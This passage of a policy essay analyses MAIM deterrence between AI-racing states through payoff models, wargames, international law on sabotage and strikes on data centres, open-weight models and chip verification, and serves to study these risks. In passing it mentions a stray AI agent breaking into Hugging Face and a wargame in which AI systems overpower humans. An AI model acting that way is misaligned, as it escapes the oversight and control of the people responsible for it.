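According to a criticism of MAIM known as the "jackpot jinx", the possible reward from superintelligence is so large, perhaps unlimited, that no threat of sabotage can make restraint the best choice. Each side would then do better by racing, and attacking the other's project would become more attractive than cooperating. Under mutual assured destruction, by contrast, mutual restraint is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

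A government that valued superintelligence infinitely would race at any chance of success, even if failure meant certain nuclear war, and no form of deterrence could stop it. The argument is therefore more interesting with limited rewards. The table uses the figures from the example, with the leader's result first, and assumes that a sprint always succeeds if the follower does not strike.

| | Follower waits | Follower strikes |
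|---|---|---|
| Leader holds back | 55, 45 | 40, 30 |
| Leader sprints | 90, 5 | 35, 30 |

When neither side can see what the other is doing, no pair of fixed choices is stable, so the critics are right about this case. If the follower waits, the leader prefers to sprint, but the follower then prefers to strike. Facing a strike, the leader would do better to hold back, in which case the follower would do better to wait.

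The game still has an equilibrium if the two sides choose at random. The leader sprints 37.5% of the time and the follower strikes 87.5% of the time, so neither can gain by changing its odds. Both sides do badly, because most of the follower's strikes hit a leader that was holding back. On average, the leader gets about 42 and the follower 30, whereas they would get 55 and 45 if the leader held back and the follower didn't strike.

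If the follower can see a sprint in time, however, it strikes only when the leader sprints, because 30 is better than 5. The leader expects this and holds back. In this example, restraint is stable as long as the follower would catch at least 64% of sprints in time and would never attack by mistake. Deterrence can therefore be stable, but that depends on good observation, which is one of the regime's weakest parts.

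RAND has published more elaborate models. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium and that pre-emptive strikes reduce stability. When Root adds shared dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse or loss of control, cooperation on nonproliferation becomes possible. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* similarly weighs the gain from being first against risks that both sides share. The results of such models depend on assumed rewards that nobody has measured.

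MAIM's supporters can answer that a race without a ladder would be even less stable. If rivals will sabotage each other anyway, an agreed order of responses at least gives governments something milder than missiles to try first, and a way to recognise when the other side is doing the same. This is a good reason to think a ladder could keep a conflict small, but a weaker reason to think it would prevent one, because in the example it does not change what either side gains by moving first.

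### Tabletop exercises and wargames

Games provide the closest thing to evidence about how people would behave in such a crisis. In August 2026, *Superpowers and AGI*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, noted that AGI's effect on competition between the United States and China had received comparatively little rigorous attention.

Intelligence Rising may be the most frequently played of these games. Its teams represent governments and technology companies racing to develop advanced AI. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), a typical session has four teams and lasts four to five hours, and governments that fall behind sometimes resort to military action. The facilitators have drawn lessons from 43 games over four years.

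TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes one session of a game in Paris with 12 players, including former officials and AI researchers. About an hour in, the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Hendrycks and colleagues' ladder does not include an export ban, so the session illustrates how rivals might disagree about what counts as escalation. But the moderator's decision to raise the odds reflects what the game's designers believe, not what a Chinese government would do.

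*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a RAND exercise called Two Moonshots. Participants played senior American officials advising the president. They first received intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company asked for government support after passing a performance threshold that it claimed was AGI.

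Participants who thought AGI would bring a lasting first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response and were more willing to consider options that could undermine crisis stability. Those who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some advantage over China to reach an understanding with it. Predd and colleagues also found that the recommendations depended on how much time participants thought they had. These results fit the worked example, in which a larger expected loss and a shorter warning time both favour striking. But the exercise ended with advice to an American president, so it cannot show how China would have responded.

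In one session of an AI Futures Project exercise, the organisers assumed a competent Chinese government that considered both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable. The AI systems won easily. In an earlier session, a similarly worried American government led an international pause, and the humans won. This suggests that the outcome depends on which country is worried, as one would expect if the United States has more leverage over AI development, but there was only one game of each kind.

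Even consistent results from a few games would be weak evidence of how often something happens. If none of six independent runs ended in an attack, the true rate could still be as high as 39% at 95% confidence. With no attacks in 43 runs, the limit would fall to about 7%, but only if the games were independent. They share rules, moderators and often the same kind of players. Players also don't risk real losses, such as the destruction of a city. The games are more useful for finding moves that planners had overlooked, such as the export ban in Paris, than for estimating the chance of war.

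## International law on sabotage and preventive force

The acts on the escalation ladder that Hendrycks and colleagues propose fall under different legal rules. In peacetime, a state may usually spy on a rival's AI project but probably may not sabotage it. Most governments and scholars think a state may not bomb the project unless the rival has attacked or is about to.

| Act against an AI project | Main rule | Position in peacetime |
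|---|---|---|
| Reading developers' messages | No general ban on espionage | Usually lawful between states, though a crime in the target country |
| Spoiling a training run by hacking | Sovereignty and non-intervention | Probably unlawful |
| Destroying equipment by hacking | The ban on force, if the damage resembles that of a physical attack | Unlawful except in self-defence or with Security Council approval |
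| Bombing a data centre | The ban on force | Unlawful, with the same exceptions |

### Espionage and covert sabotage

No treaty generally forbids peacetime espionage, and most governments practise it. The method used to spy can still be unlawful, for instance if an intruder damages a developer's systems while copying its model weights.

The most detailed guide to the rules on hacking is the Tallinn Manual, a non-binding text that a group of lawyers wrote at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia. According to its second edition (2017), a state violates another's sovereignty if its hacking causes physical damage or a loss of function in the other's territory, even if the computers belong to a company. The lawyers could not agree about milder interference, such as altering data, which a saboteur might do to spoil an AI model. France takes a broad view of what violates sovereignty,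 while Britain has denied that sovereignty by itself is a rule that hacking can break.

Both countries accept the rule against intervention. In its 1986 judgment on Nicaragua's case against the United States, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, held that a state may not coerce another in matters the other is free to decide, and that no rule limits a state's armaments unless the state has accepted one. AI research seems to be a matter that each state is free to decide, so sabotage meant to make a government abandon it would probably be unlawful. Lawyers disagree about whether sabotage can be coercive if the victim never notices it. Unnoticed sabotage may therefore be easier to defend legally than the recognisable sabotage that Hendrycks and Khoja want to use as a signal.

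A state that has suffered an unlawful act may respond with a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act meant to make the wrongdoer stop. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, countermeasures must be proportionate, must not involve force, and should be reversible where possible. A state cannot justify sabotaging a rival's recursion as a countermeasure, because no general rule of international law prohibits building AI. The victim of such sabotage, however, could disrupt some of the attacker's systems as a countermeasure, though it would act at its own risk. If the intruder turned out to be a private company's stray AI agent, as at Hugging Face, the victim might have retaliated against a government that was not responsible.

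### When a cyberattack counts as force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits "the threat or use of force" against other states. Under the Tallinn Manual, a cyber operation counts as a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a physical attack that would count as one. Killing people or destroying equipment clearly qualifies. In less obvious cases, the factors include how severe the effects are, how quickly and directly they follow, and whether the operation has a military character. The manual's first edition reports that its legal experts agreed Stuxnet was a use of force but disagreed about whether it was an armed attack.

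By this test, hacking that burned out a thousand chips would probably count as force, while hacking that wasted three months of training probably would not, even if it delayed the project more. Shutting down a data centre without breaking anything is harder to classify.

Only an armed attack allows the victim to use force in self-defence, and states and courts disagree about what counts as one. In 1986 the International Court of Justice reserved the term for the gravest uses of force. The United States has long held that any unlawful use of force can qualify, so it might claim a right to answer the destruction of AI chips with missiles.

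### Self-defence and threats that have not yet formed

The UN Charter allows force in two cases. The Security Council can authorise it, but the United States and China are permanent members and could veto authorisation of any strike on their own projects. Article 51 also preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A state that claims self-defence must report its action to the Council and, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes, justify it.

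The usual test for using force before an attack arrives comes from an incident in 1837, when British forces crossed from Canada into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamer supplying Canadian rebels. The American Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, later argued that the threat had to be immediate and overwhelming, leaving "no choice of means and no moment for deliberation", as quoted in Karnavas's *The Israeli Strike on Iran*. The United States and many other countries accept self-defence against an imminent attack, according to Duke University's *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026). Middle East Eye reports that others, especially in the Global South, reject self-defence even against an imminent attack.

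Force against a threat that has not yet formed has far less support than force against an imminent attack. After Israel bombed Osirak, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 487* (1981) condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the Charter. All 15 members, including the United States, voted in favour, according to the Council's voting record. The resolution supported compensation for Iraq but imposed no sanctions on Israel. In its explanation, quoted in Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"* (2026), the United States said that a country's military capacity "to injure or even to destroy another State" does not by itself justify defensive force.

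In the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025), Terry Gill, an emeritus professor of military law, gives the main objection to a wider right of self-defence. If states could use force against any attack that a hostile rival might make one day, self-defence would be almost the same as preventive war. In an AI race, China and the United States could each invoke such a right against the other at the same time.

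Most legal commentary on the June 2025 attacks on Iran followed this reasoning. *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (Opinio Juris, 2025) called them "manifest violations" of the Charter, and Just Security reported that the scholar Marko Milanovic thought Israel's operation was almost certainly illegal. *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law* (Lieber Institute) argued the opposite, because it judged imminence partly by context, including Israeli intelligence that Iran planned to attack.

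The American defence of the 2026 attack on Iran mostly avoided the question of imminence. Reed Rubinstein, the State Department's legal adviser, argued in a memorandum of 21 April (reprinted by the Jewish Virtual Library as *Operation Epic Fury and International Law*, 2026) that the United States and Israel were already in an armed conflict with Iran and so did not need to show that a new attack was imminent. Just Security's critique of the memorandum argues that an existing conflict does not make the original resort to force lawful, and that Rubinstein identified no Iranian attack on either country since the June 2025 war. It adds that further negotiations were due the following week, which makes it hard to call force necessary.

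In a footnote to the memorandum, Rubinstein argues that the last effective chance to defend against a nuclear attack by a hostile regime may come before the regime has the bomb. A government that feared a rival's superintelligence could make the same argument, since it might be unable to defend itself once the rival had built it. But Rubinstein's argument also relies on decades of Iranian attacks and threats to destroy Israel, and nothing similar accompanies an American or Chinese company's research.

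### Whether a training run could justify a strike

A training run is not an armed attack, because it consists of calculations on the owner's chips, usually in the owner's country, and involves no violence against anyone abroad. To call it an imminent attack, a rival would have to show that the owner intended to attack with the finished AI.

Gill writes that even a fairly broad reading of self-defence would require persuasive evidence that the opponent could soon launch a serious attack, concrete steps towards one, and no other way to prevent it. A recursion close to superintelligence might meet the first condition. It would not by itself be a concrete step towards an attack, because a company might run it for profit, and it would be hard to claim that there was no other way to prevent an attack while talks continued. Plans to use the AI to disable a country's nuclear forces, if that country's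 spies found them, would make the case much stronger. A strike on a half-built data centre would almost certainly not qualify as self-defence.

Rehman and his colleagues called the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war". They see the bid for dominance as the coercive act, and sabotage as a proportionate way to preserve a balance of power. General Orvil Anderson made a similar argument about Soviet weapons early in the Cold War. This may be a reasonable political argument, but the UN Charter does not treat a shift in the balance of power, however large, as an armed attack.

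On the orthodox reading, MAIM's threats are a legal problem even if nobody carries them out. The ICJ advised in 1996 that if a use of force would be illegal, so is the threat to use it. It declined to say that merely possessing nuclear weapons was an unlawful threat, and a nuclear power can say that it threatens only lawful retaliation. A state that threatened to bomb a rival's data centre if a recursion began could not say the same, because it would be threatening to use force first.

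Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to adapt as officials understand the danger. Lubin (2025) supports part of their complaint in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, where he finds that international law does not adequately regulate peacetime military preparations with disruptive technology. But changing the rule on force would be difficult. Many lawyers regard it as a peremptory norm, one that states cannot set aside by ordinary agreement, and Gill thinks a new exception would need the support of nearly all states. He doesn't count silence, such as the muted reaction to al-Kibar, as support.

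States have sometimes tolerated force without a clear legal basis. Gill suggests as examples the American quarantine of Cuba in 1962, NATO's intervention in Kosovo in 1999 and possibly the strike on al-Kibar. In each case a negotiated settlement was almost impossible and the attacker limited its force to what the emergency required. States might also tolerate a single strike after talks had failed, but they probably would not tolerate a campaign against dozens of data centres and chip plants.

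A plea of necessity can also excuse a state for breaking international law in an emergency. Under the 2001 articles on state responsibility, the act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state or the international community. Necessity fits the fear of losing control of AI better than self-defence does, because an accident is not an armed attack.

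In a 1997 case about a dam that Hungary had abandoned on environmental grounds, the ICJ accepted that a distant peril could count as imminent under a plea of necessity, but only if it was certain and inevitable. Hungary could not show this, and a government worried about AI would have the same difficulty while experts disagree about the risk. A state also cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the emergency, which would weaken the claim of any country racing to build superintelligence. A country without a frontier project would have a stronger claim, but perhaps less ability to carry out the sabotage. Necessity cannot excuse breaking a peremptory norm, so it would probably cover only sabotage short of force.

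*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty whose parties would recognise superintelligence development anywhere as a threat to them all. They would also agree in advance that sabotage or military action meeting the treaty's requirements is not aggression. This might make an attack on a signatory lawful, but a treaty cannot take away the rights of a country that has not signed it.

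### Data centres as targets in war

In an armed conflict, further rules govern what each side may attack, and they apply equally to aggressor and victim. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that Iran's bombardment itself began an armed conflict with the UAE and Bahrain. A peacetime strike on a rival's AI project would also begin one, so the attacker would need both a right to use force and a lawful target.

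The duty of distinction requires attackers to spare civilian objects. A data centre is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage. One that processes intelligence or runs AI that selects targets would qualify. A data centre does not qualify merely because its owner has a contract with the armed forces or because it was used to train a model that the army now runs elsewhere.

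This is awkward for MAIM because a site running today's military software may be a lawful target, while a site training a much more powerful model may not be, unless the armed forces plan to use the site or already depend on its work. An attacker would need good evidence of such plans, because the prevailing view is that attackers must treat an object as civilian when in doubt.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed that the Amazon data centres they hit supported the enemy's military and intelligence activities (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, *In the Line of Fire*, 2026). Nobody has publicly shown that these sites did so. Just Security's analysis notes that the United States normally requires contractors to keep its defence data on American soil or military premises. Iranian state television said the attacks were meant to identify the centres' role, which an attacker has to establish before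 striking. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) considers the legal argument for hitting a data centre serious if the centre materially supports military operations, but does not find that the public record establishes this for the Gulf sites. Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, call the Iranian attacks likely war crimes.

If a data centre serves both soldiers and civilians, the whole building can become a military objective. An attack must still be proportionate, meaning the expected civilian harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. According to Just Security, the United States and Israel do not count damage to civilian servers inside such a building, while the International Committee of the Red Cross does. Both approaches count foreseeable deaths, for example if a hospital loses a service its patients depend on, but not inconvenience, such as trouble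 with a banking app. Moffet and Travers think bombing a shared site risks being indiscriminate because a missile cannot hit only the military servers.

Backups also reduce, but do not eliminate, the advantage of destroying a site, which leaves less to weigh against the civilian harm. For an AI project, this makes destroying weights that are backed up elsewhere harder to justify than destroying scarce chips.

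The duty of precaution requires an attacker to take feasible steps to reduce civilian harm. In the Red Cross's view, this could mean disabling a data centre's military servers by hacking instead of bombing the building. Defenders also have duties, and Just Security gives the example of South Korea, which built a separate data centre for its armed forces, so a North Korean attack in 2017 did not affect civilian data. Separation is harder when military work runs on a commercial cloud that crosses borders. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that a country at war might feel compelled to strike data centres in neutral states, which could widen the conflict.

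### What legality changes in practice

A doubtful legal case did not stop the attacks on Iran, but it affected how much help the attackers received. Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026) reports that on the first day of the 2026 war, Britain, France and Germany said they had not taken part and neither endorsed nor condemned the strikes, while Canada and Australia expressed support. Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026) reports that Spain, and at first Britain, restricted military cooperation because they considered the war illegal. The United States would probably depend on allied bases for a campaign against Chinese AI sites, so similar restrictions could make its threat less believable. Legal objections alone might make little difference, since Fuhrmann and Kreps found that the prospect of international condemnation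 did not seem to discourage past attackers.

The law matters more for how the target may respond. If China bombed a data centre in Texas to stop recursive AI self-improvement, the United States could treat this as an armed attack and respond with force, and its NATO allies could lawfully join in. The response would have to be necessary and proportionate, but it could extend beyond the AI sector. If China instead spoiled a training run without damaging equipment, the United States would probably be entitled only to countermeasures short of force. A state that wants to limit its rival's lawful options therefore has a reason to prefer covert sabotage, even though the rival may not recognise it as a warning.

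## Deterrence among many states, companies and open models

Delaney's estimate considers only Chinese attacks on American AI, but other countries also have reason to fear it. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect its project to be disabled if "any" rival thinks the risk is unacceptable. With more rivals, it is more likely that at least one will think so.

### How the risks add up

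Suppose five states are watching a project, and each independently has a 10% chance of acting against it. The chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The threat can therefore be strong even if no single rival is likely to act.

The chance of a mistaken attack grows in the same way. In the table, each state also has an assumed 2% chance of wrongly attacking an ordinary project.

| States able to attack | Chance of an attack on a dangerous project | Chance of an attack on an ordinary project |
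|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 2 | 19% | 4% |
| 5 | 41% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 18% |

On these figures, adding states strengthens deterrence on balance because the gap between the two columns widens. But with five states watching, a government that respects the red line still has a one-in-ten chance of being attacked, which is poor assurance. Philosophers call a related problem the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several parties can act alone, the most alarmed party decides for everyone, and it may be the most alarmed because it has the worst information.

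The five states probably wouldn't decide independently. If they all relied on the same satellite images and always reached the same verdict, the chance of an attack would stay at 10%. Each might also wait for another to take the risk, which game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose stopping the project is worth 100 to every state, and attacking costs the attacker 50. A state on its own would certainly attack. If there are two states and each chooses at random, each attacks half the time in equilibrium, and the chance that at least one attacks is 75%. With five states, each attacks only 16% of the time, and the chance that at least one attacks falls to 58%. Adding states can therefore weaken the threat of an attack, even though every state wants the project stopped.

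Covert sabotage also leaves the victim with more suspects. In the first example, if someone sabotages the project, the chance that any particular state was involved is about 24%. An American government that automatically blamed China would usually be wrong, even leaving aside stray AI agents. Even if deterrence works without attribution, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue, the victim has to decide whom to retaliate against. Cold War strategists worried about "catalytic" war, in which a third country draws the two superpowers into fighting each other. Sabotage that looked Chinese could draw the United States and China into fighting in the same way, whether or not the real attacker intended it.

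### Russia

Russia has thousands of nuclear weapons but no AI developer near the frontier. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it cannot compete in any other way. China might hope to catch up by stealing model weights, but Russia has far fewer chips to run them on.

Russia also has less to lose from retaliation in kind. The United States could answer Chinese sabotage by damaging Chinese AI projects, but Russia has no comparable project to damage. The United States would have to retaliate against something else, such as Russia's power grid or armed forces, which would be a greater escalation. Russia is already under many economic sanctions, so new ones would probably have less effect.

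But if Russia attacked only American projects, it might hand the lead to China. Russia would have to sabotage both countries' projects or trust China with superintelligence. It would face a similar problem if MAIM succeeded. Delaney says MAIM's supporters hope the United States and China will slowly advance together, which might reassure those two countries but would leave Russia behind both.

Russia could also respond by changing how it controls its nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues warn that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. Automating these decisions would make a disarming strike less attractive but a false alarm more dangerous.

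### Middle powers and host states

Countries such as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands are very unlikely to bomb an American or Chinese data centre, but they could withhold supplies that AI projects need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. A government can cut off a supply by itself if its supplier has no substitute, but if two countries can replace each other, both have to refuse. If each independently has a 10% chance of refusing, the chance that both do is 1%. Withholding supplies also works slowly, because the chips already installed keep running.

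The research organisation Forethought published a plan for middle powers that relies on the United States needing their help against China. The middle powers would host data centres, invest in AI companies and support American foreign policy in return for access to the best AI. If the United States refused them access, they would threaten to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead. Later, they might demand kill switches on American data centres, so that they could destroy the sites if the United States broke the deal.

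This threat is meant to keep middle powers from being left out. It would do little to prevent superintelligence, because a middle power that carried it out would speed up China's project. The plan also includes demanding a pause if the United States seems to be heading for global dominance, but Forethought thinks Washington might refuse. Forethought also acknowledges that keeping more countries powerful could make war more likely, and that alerting them to superintelligence could make superintelligence arrive sooner.

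MIRI wants countries to cooperate to prevent superintelligence. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares its proposed agreement to the defensive military alliances that former enemies have sometimes formed against an urgent common threat. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), members could use sanctions and asset restrictions against countries developing superintelligence, and narrow cyber or military operations if other methods failed. The treaty text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would require members to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against outsiders. A small country could therefore contribute by enforcing export controls, without taking part in attacks.

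A coalition that votes before it attacks is less likely to attack by mistake, but its threat may be weaker. If three of five members had to agree and each independently had a 10% chance of favouring an attack, the coalition would attack less than 1% of the time, compared with 41% if any one member could act alone. Members would share evidence and try to persuade one another, so the real chance of a joint attack could be much higher. But the United States or China could press members one at a time, for example by offering a wavering member better access to AI or threatening to withdraw military protection.

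Host states have part of someone else's AGI project on their territory. If companies trained frontier models at Stargate UAE, the United Arab Emirates would be exposed to attack because of decisions made in California and Washington. A rival might find it easier to threaten the host than to threaten the United States, and the host could shut the site down without an attack. The United States would then have to convince both the rival and the host that it would defend the site. It would have to make its intentions clear, as with the earlier American guarantees that Mazarr and colleagues studied.

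Taiwan has the same problem on a larger scale because of its chip plants. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis over the island more likely to become a war.

### Companies as the deterred party

A rival would threaten the American government, but a private company would probably decide whether to start a recursion. Delaney recognises this but models the United States as a single decision-maker. He defends the simplification partly by saying that the government would probably take a more active role if China carried out attacks. But if China had already attacked, deterrence would have failed.

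A company may have good reasons to ignore a threat that would restrain its government. Suppose a recursion is worth 30 to the company that starts it, and the resulting attack does 10 in damage to each of five American companies, including that one. That company still gains 20, even though the five together lose 20. It would also suffer only a small part of the harm from a war. If each of the five independently had a 10% chance of starting a recursion against the government's wishes, the chance that at least one would do so is again about 41%. The government therefore has to restrain even the least cautious company.

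The US government can put great pressure on AI companies. Forethought says the government threatened to destroy Anthropic when the company insisted that its AI not be used for legal mass surveillance. The Commerce Department has also tightened its rules on data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Neither case required the government to detect and stop a research programme that could become uncontrollable within months.

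To stop a company's recursion, officials would have to find out about it, decide that it had crossed a line and verify that the company had stopped. They could start only once the company knew what its own systems were doing, and OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. Requiring companies to notify the government before scaling up automated research would save time, if they obeyed. The government would then have to convince the foreign rival that it had given the order and that the company had complied.

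A threat against China might reach the people in charge more directly. Delaney considers it somewhat accurate to treat China as a single actor, because private companies make fewer of the key decisions there. But foreign governments that treat China this way might assume that anything a Chinese company did was state policy, even if the Chinese government had not known about it.

A rival could also threaten companies directly, as Iran did in the Gulf. But construction of the large AI projects there generally continued, so a rival could not count on such threats to stop a company.

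### Open-weight models

A threat can prevent a developer from publishing a model's weights, but it cannot reverse a release, because there is no longer a single project to disable. Even if bombing the developer's data centre delayed its next model, everyone who had downloaded the current one would still have a copy.

Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that they had lagged by an average of four months since January on an index that combines many tests. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures how many days open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. On 3 December, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

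The lag seems to be longer for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The UK AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The true gap may be wider, because *How far behind are open models* suggests that public tests understate it by almost a factor of two. Correcting for that would raise Raschka's 93 days to about six months.

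Even if MAIM stopped every closed project just short of a recursion, open-weight models would reach the same point in well under a year if they kept improving at their current pace. MAIM's proponents want the standoff to last for some years. Open-weight progress might slow as the gap narrowed, because some developers are believed to rely on distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one. But open-weight models could give many more countries and companies a starting point for their own recursion without overtaking the closed models.

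Those countries and companies would still need chips. The Japanese trade site @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由* reports that an earlier model, Kimi K3, is too large to run locally in practice. A recursion would need a great many copies running at once. Open weights therefore increase the number of possible projects, but not everyone with a computer could run a recursion. A large project built on an open model would need data centres that rivals could find.

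Open models could make an attack less likely, since a country that can download a model only four months behind the frontier has less reason to fear being dominated. This reassurance would weaken during recursive self-improvement, because if progress became ten times as fast, a four-month lag would equal more than three years of progress at the old pace.

### Denying chips and weights

Hendrycks and colleagues rely on nonproliferation, not deterrence, to restrain terrorists and small pariah states. Barnett and Scher give the basic reason, which is that it is difficult to punish a suicide terrorist after an attack.

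Hendrycks and colleagues would treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need licences that recorded each chip and its recipient, and inspectors would check the chips' locations against those records. The chips could also use signal delays to estimate which country they were in, and shut down if moved to a forbidden one. Companies would protect their model weights against terrorists and disloyal employees. Governments would agree to ban the release of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

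They think rivals could cooperate on this because neither side gains if terrorists get such technology. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its nuclear and chemical weapons for the same reason.

Some evidence suggests that denying chips slows AI development, although it concerns Chinese companies rather than terrorists. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that the developer of the GLM models delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. It estimates that the restrictions, together with better defences against distillation, could put Chinese models up to nine months behind. But DeepSeek is adopting Chinese-made chips, so the effect may not last. The restrictions also conflict with deterrence in one respect, because a wider gap between the United States and China gives China more reason to fear American dominance and therefore to sabotage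 American projects.

Chip controls would work better against a recursion than against other dangerous uses. A terrorist group would struggle to get enough chips to run thousands of AI researchers, but it would need far fewer to ask one model for help with a weapon. Only controlling the weights would prevent that, and the proposed ban may already be late. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2025 that some advanced AI systems without safeguards already outscored experts on many virology tests. Open-weight models lag by less than a year, so they have probably reached similar scores since then, though a high score does not mean that a model could guide a novice through the laboratory work.

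Restricting open models would also have drawbacks for defenders. @IT recounts that when Hugging Face was attacked, safeguards on closed frontier models blocked its requests for help, so the company used a GLM model instead. In late July 2026, the White House suggested it might ban American companies from using Chinese models, and 235 companies eventually signed a letter opposing restrictions on open models. Such a ban would have left the weights on computers elsewhere. Nearly all of the largest and most capable open-weight models are Chinese, so an effective limit on releases would need China's agreement.

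## From threats to verified restraint

MAIM's proponents see the threat of sabotage as a step toward an agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the standoff "is not meant to persist for decades". They expect fear of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections, which would then reduce that fear. They also expect agreed limits to replace unilateral threats. Rivals would eventually supervise a slow intelligence recursion together, accept only a low risk of losing control, and share the benefits.

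The first step relies on the danger of a mistaken attack, which even a state with an ordinary AI programme faces. Suppose such a state sees a 10% chance of a mistaken attack that would do 100 units of damage, an expected loss of 10. If letting in inspectors cut the chance to 2%, the expected loss would fall by 8, so the state should accept them as long as it expects to lose less than 8 from leaked secrets. A state secretly seeking dominance would probably refuse, which would give its rivals a clue, but an honest state with valuable secrets might refuse too.

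### From spying to joint off-switches

Hendrycks and colleagues list four things that could make MAIM more stable: espionage, verification, sabotage and joint off-switches. States spy and sabotage on their own, but they can use verification and joint off-switches to monitor and stop projects together. States would probably start with spying, which needs nobody's permission, and adopt joint off-switches last, though the list does not set an order.

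Inspections could correct many of the spies' mistakes. In the earlier example of a warning system, only 18 of 67 alarms were true. Suppose inspectors visited all 67 programmes, recognised 95% of the secret bids and wrongly accused 2% of the ordinary programmes. They would confirm about 17 real bids and make one false accusation, so the share of true alarms would rise from 27% to about 95%. This assumes that the inspectors' errors are independent of the spies', which is plausible if the inspectors can see inside the building.

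A joint off-switch would let rivals stop a project without attacking it. One possible design is a chip that stops working unless it regularly receives a new permit from both governments. A mistaken shutdown would delay work but leave the chips intact, so a government could order a shutdown on weaker evidence than it would need for a missile strike.

Deciding who could use the switch is difficult. If a shutdown needed both governments' consent, the accused government would refuse. If either could order one, China could turn off American data centres during a war over Taiwan. The two sides could limit the switch to the largest research sites, but armed forces may come to depend on those sites too.

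### What inspectors could verify

An agreement could set a compute threshold, the amount of computing power above which a violation becomes possible. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains that inspectors would then have to account for all but that amount of the world's compute. If a hidden project needed 100,000 H100 chips, for example, they would have to account for about 99.4% of the 15.7 million in Epoch AI's worldwide count. The paper covers only specialised AI chips and does not consider whether consumer graphics chips could also be used to break an agreement.

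| Method | What it could show | What it could miss | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip location and accounting | Where declared chips are and whether any are missing | Undeclared chips, and what the declared ones are doing | Partly in use, partly new but possible with existing technology |
| Data-centre inspection | What equipment is at a site | Work done between visits | Usable now |
| Monitoring of training runs and other work | Whether the chips are doing what their owner declared | Work at undeclared sites | Mostly research proposals |
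| AI-assisted inspection | Whether a project obeys agreed limits, without revealing its secrets | Violations that the AI fails to recognise | Speculative |

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes three ways of checking a chip's location. One of them, video inspection of data centres, is relatively established. The other two are new to export enforcement but could be introduced with existing technology or procedures.

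One way to check where chips are is to ask their owner at short notice to return a random selection. If the owner had secretly sold 1% of its chips, a request for 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one that was missing (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Another way is to measure how quickly a chip responds to a signal from a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that responds within 10 milliseconds, including the signal's travel both ways, must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. The owner can delay the response to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer unless another device can respond in its place.

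*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as deployable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. The most demanding audits would add short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception. The paper quotes an earlier judgement that these are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

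The IAEA's nuclear inspections are the usual model for verifying limits on AI development. Its inspectors can take samples from a building and find traces of uranium long after someone has removed the material. But a recursion, in which AI systems develop more capable AI systems, leaves no comparable traces, and a company could switch its chips to permitted work before inspectors arrived.

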